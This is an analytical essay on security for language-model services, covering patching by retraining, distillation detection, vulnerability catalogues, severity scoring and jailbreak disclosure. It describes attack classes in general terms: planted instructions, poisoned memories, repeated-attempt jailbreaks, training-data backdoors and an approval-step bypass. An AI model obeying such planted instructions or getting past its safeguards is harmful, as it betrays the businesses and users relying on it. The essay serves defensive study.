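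Retraining can also change behaviour that the developers wanted to keep, because the model uses the same weights for many kinds of text. Imagine a tiny model that judges requests by two features. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the text asks for an action, and the second, $x_2$, is 1 if it mentions an unknown address. The model obeys with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

With weights of (2, 1), an attack that has both features scores 3, so the model obeys it 95% of the time. An honest request with only the first feature scores 2, and the model obeys it 88% of the time. To discourage the attack, a training step subtracts a multiple of the attack's features from the weights. With a multiple of one, the weights become (1, 0). Both texts now score 1, and the model obeys each 73% of the time. The training step made the model less likely to obey the honest request, even though that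 request wasn't in the training data.

Developers reduce this problem by training on honest requests as well. Weights of (3, −4) would make the model obey the honest request 95% of the time and the attack only 27%. But a real model receives too many kinds of request for developers to include an example of each. Although conventional patches also break things, programmers can read the changed lines and look up which parts of the program use them, which they can't do with a small change to billions of weights.

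*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European body ETSI, requires developers to provide security patches "where possible" and to have plans for when they can't. It also advises them to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests.

### One model behind many products

When customers install a program on their own computers, they each have to install every security patch themselves. If 10,000 companies use the program and half take more than a month to update it, attackers still have 5,000 targets a month after the patch is released. A provider that hosts a model used in 10,000 products can protect them all the same day by changing the model once. Until it does, someone who discovers a weakness in the model can try it against all of those products.

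A fast central fix can also cause trouble for the products' owners, who may not have tested their software with the new model. ETSI suggests that developers offer previews and numbered versions of their APIs so that customers can evaluate a change first. This is sensible, but it loses part of the advantage of a central fix, because the weakness remains if the wholesaler stays on the old version to keep its assistant predictable.

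Software had widely shared flaws and central fixes before language models existed. A flaw in a popular library can affect thousands of programs, and a webmail company can repair its service for everyone at once. But a competent programmer can often repair an open-source library without waiting for its maker, while the wholesaler can't repair its provider's model and can only restrict what its own assistant does.

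### When every query looks normal

An attempted SQL injection usually contains text that doesn't belong in a name field, whereas a query from someone copying a model may contain nothing unusual. The wholesaler and a copier could send a model the same request to plan a delivery route and explain its reasoning. Both would get the answer the service is meant to provide, and they would differ only in how they used it.

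A provider may be able to tell a copier from an ordinary user by looking at many queries together. Suppose the queries from an account are independent and each one multiplies the odds that a copier owns the account by 1.01. After $n$ queries, the odds have grown by a factor of $1.01^n$, which is about 21,000 for 1,000 queries but only 1.7 for 56. The customer requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded averaged 56 per account. Linking accounts therefore matters more than studying any single message.

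Distillation doesn't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability because the copier breaks the provider's terms without exploiting a mistake in its code. No patch could block the copier's questions without also blocking similar questions from legitimate customers. Ticket sellers have a similar problem with scalpers who use software to buy concert tickets, since each purchase looks like a fan's. Jailbreaks and planted instructions more often look suspicious individually, though a patient attacker can disguise those too.

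### The case that little of this is new

Many security professionals would find most of this familiar. Engineers described confused deputies decades before anyone built an agent on a language model, and criminals were already stealing credentials and flooding websites with requests. An email that deceives an assistant also resembles one that deceives an accounts clerk. No company has found a way to prevent that deception entirely, so companies limit the damage, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments. Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at the security firm Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that agents are more like insider threats than like ordinary parts of an application. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* points to a similar view among experts who saw a malicious prompt in Amazon's Q programming assistant as a known kind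 of risk that AI had amplified.

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* questions whether the mixing of data and instructions sets AI apart from other software as much as AI researchers believe. CWE mostly classifies weaknesses by the insecure behaviour they produce, whether that behaviour comes from code, settings or training data. MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. It names only four weaknesses as specific to AI. Three of them also appear in MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, alongside 13 conventional ones such as missing authorisation and unnecessary privileges.

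MITRE can also describe an AI flaw without explaining the model. In one of the four entries, MITRE assumes that nobody can directly control a generative model's output and attributes the flaw to the product's failure to check that output, which a programmer can correct.

Many published flaws in AI products have had ordinary fixes:

- In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a crafted prompt could bypass the step that asks a person before the agent runs code. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, tells users to upgrade to version 0.8.5.
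- Eclipse Theia, a platform for programming tools, automatically loaded prompt files from any project the user opened, so a stranger's project could rewrite the agent's system prompt. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only versions before 1.71.0 as affected.
- The security firm Expel was tracking 50 catalogued flaws associated with Claude. For the three it ranks highest, Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* gives a version of Claude Code that fixes the problem.

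These cases are good evidence that conventional engineering can prevent a lot of harm, but they don't show that the models stopped following planted instructions. Although Amazon's update repaired the approval step, a crafted prompt may still cause the model to propose the same code. The cases are also a biased sample, because flaws with ordinary fixes are the easiest to catalogue and some providers exclude jailbreaks from the catalogue.

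The comparison with a gullible clerk also has limits. An attacker can rehearse on the wholesaler's model, whereas a fraudster has no exact copy of the clerk to practise on. The attacker may then be able to use whatever worked against every other business that rents the model, while an email that fools one clerk won't necessarily fool clerks at other companies.

### Old, altered and new

Existing security theory explains some of the attacks described earlier, but others depend on how models learn. The classification below is a judgement, and several rows are open to dispute.

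| Mechanism | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API keys | Old | A thief uses a valid credential until the owner cancels it |
| Leaks through timing and packet sizes | Old | Shared caches and encrypted traffic leaked before, and separation and filler still help |
| Overload and runaway costs | Altered | A short text can make a model or agent work for a very long time |
| Hidden instructions | Altered | The agent is a confused deputy, but almost any sentence could be an attack |
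| Poisoned documents and memories | Altered | Search spam is old, but an agent may now act on it |
| Distillation | Altered | Firms have long imitated rivals' products, but here the product's normal output trains the imitation |
| Jailbreaks by repeated attempts | New | The refusal is a learned tendency, so success is a matter of probability |
| Recovery of memorised training data | New | The model has stored passages that nobody chose to store |
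| Backdoors from training data | New | The backdoor has no separate code for a reviewer to find and remove |

Of these risks, hidden instructions are the one whose classification as old, new or altered matters most in practice. People who see them as an old risk will use permissions and approval steps, which work, while those who see them as new will be less surprised when the model obeys a stranger despite every filter. "Altered" seems the right label because a company needs both those controls and the expectation that filters can fail.

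### How the catalogues have adapted

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes kinds of weakness, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each flaw in a specific product. SQL injection, for example, has its own CWE entry and thousands of CVE records. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that CWE gained a separate view of AI-related weaknesses in April. In October, CWE added stages specific to AI development, so an entry can now record that a weakness arose in training.

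By November 2026, 29 CVE records cited the CWE entry for prompt injection, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre. The number of catalogued cases is higher, since Microsoft filed EchoLeak under the broader category of command injection. The terminology is also unsettled. An older CWE entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1039*, treats jailbreaking a chatbot as a form of prompt injection, but according to the newer one, a jailbreak may have a different root cause.

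OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. "Unbounded consumption", which covers overload, uncontrolled bills and model copying, rose from tenth place to sixth.

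Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list of LLM risks, but it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the danger, so the ranking is better read as expert opinion than as a measurement. OWASP's main advice is to assume that attackers will get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can do, much as David C recommends.

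MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques used to attack AI systems, as Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* explains. Such a catalogue can include copying a model, even though the copier exploits no faulty code. OWASP says the 2026 edition of its list refers to both ATLAS and CWE, so a developer can look up a risk, how attackers exploit it and the underlying weakness.

ETSI published its requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and turned them into a full European standard that December. Developers must tell the companies that use their models about any threats the developers can't resolve, and those companies must tell their users. The wholesaler's provider, for example, would have to tell the wholesaler that the model may follow instructions in emails, and the wholesaler would have to warn its staff. Developers who offer an API must also protect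 it against attacks, for instance by limiting how fast customers can send queries. ETSI acknowledges in the standard that AI systems will carry a higher risk even with all these controls.

### Scoring severity

Most CVE records include a score out of ten from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on fixed questions such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the flaw exposes data. CIRCL lists two recent prompt injection flaws that both score 5.3 under CVSS 4.0. In REMS, a monitoring product, any user with an account could get the assistant to reveal its system prompt. In DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, an attacker without an account could also alter data and disrupt the program, but only if a user took some action first. Under the older CVSS 3.1, the REMS flaw scored 4.3 and the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw scored 6.3.

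CVSS rates how complex an attack is but not how often it succeeds. A prompt injection that works every time could therefore get the same score as one that works once in 1,000 tries. A score also applies to one product, while the same weakness in a model might be trivial in a chatbot and disastrous in an agent that makes payments.

OWASP is developing a supplement to CVSS called AIVSS. Huang (2026) announced the latest draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS adds factors such as how independently an agent acts and whether somebody could manipulate its goals, according to Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. OWASP intends the scores to help companies decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or switch it off. The added factors make AIVSS better suited to agents than CVSS alone, but rating an agent's autonomy will depend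 more on the scorer's judgement than deciding whether an attacker needs an account.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Under a policy from November 2025, OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other failures of model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI also generally gives no identifier to flaws on its own servers.

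Excluding server flaws makes sense if identifiers are meant to tell customers which update to install, because OpenAI repairs its own servers. Microsoft took a different view of EchoLeak, which received an identifier even though customers had nothing to install. A public record at least lets customers ask whether the flaw affected them. Zafran, a security firm, argues that fixes take longer when AI-specific problems have no identifiers. A working group formed in August 2024 is drafting guidance on which of these problems should be eligible for CVE identifiers.

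There is a reasonable case for including jailbreaks in the CVE catalogue. A jailbreak lets someone do what the provider tried to prevent, and a universal one could do far more harm than the system prompt leak in REMS, which has a CVE record. The main difficulty is meeting the requirements for a record. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial scheme for AI companies that find software flaws, requires reproducible evidence and a range of affected versions. A jailbreak can't easily meet either requirement if it works one time in five on three companies' models and one of those companies then retrains a classifier overnight. Counting every rewording as a separate flaw would also fill the catalogue with near-duplicates. A separate register that recorded success rates and test dates would probably suit jailbreaks better.

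Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, already cover both software vulnerabilities and manipulated model behaviour. GitLab credits a researcher in its bounty programme with finding a prompt injection flaw, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the fixed versions. Anthropic has offered bounties for universal jailbreaks, for which researchers report a method of attack instead of a faulty version.

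How researchers should report jailbreaks is still in dispute. OpenAI asks people who find ordinary vulnerabilities to keep the details private until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. The two sides can usually agree on when a faulty line of code has reached that point, but they may disagree about a jailbreak. A provider might reduce the success rate from 20% to 1% and consider the matter closed, while the researcher knows that someone could try 100 times. Publishing the method would help other developers test their models, but it would also help people who could not have found it themselves. If the method works on several companies' models, the researcher has to warn all of them, and everyone has to keep the details private until the slowest company has responded.
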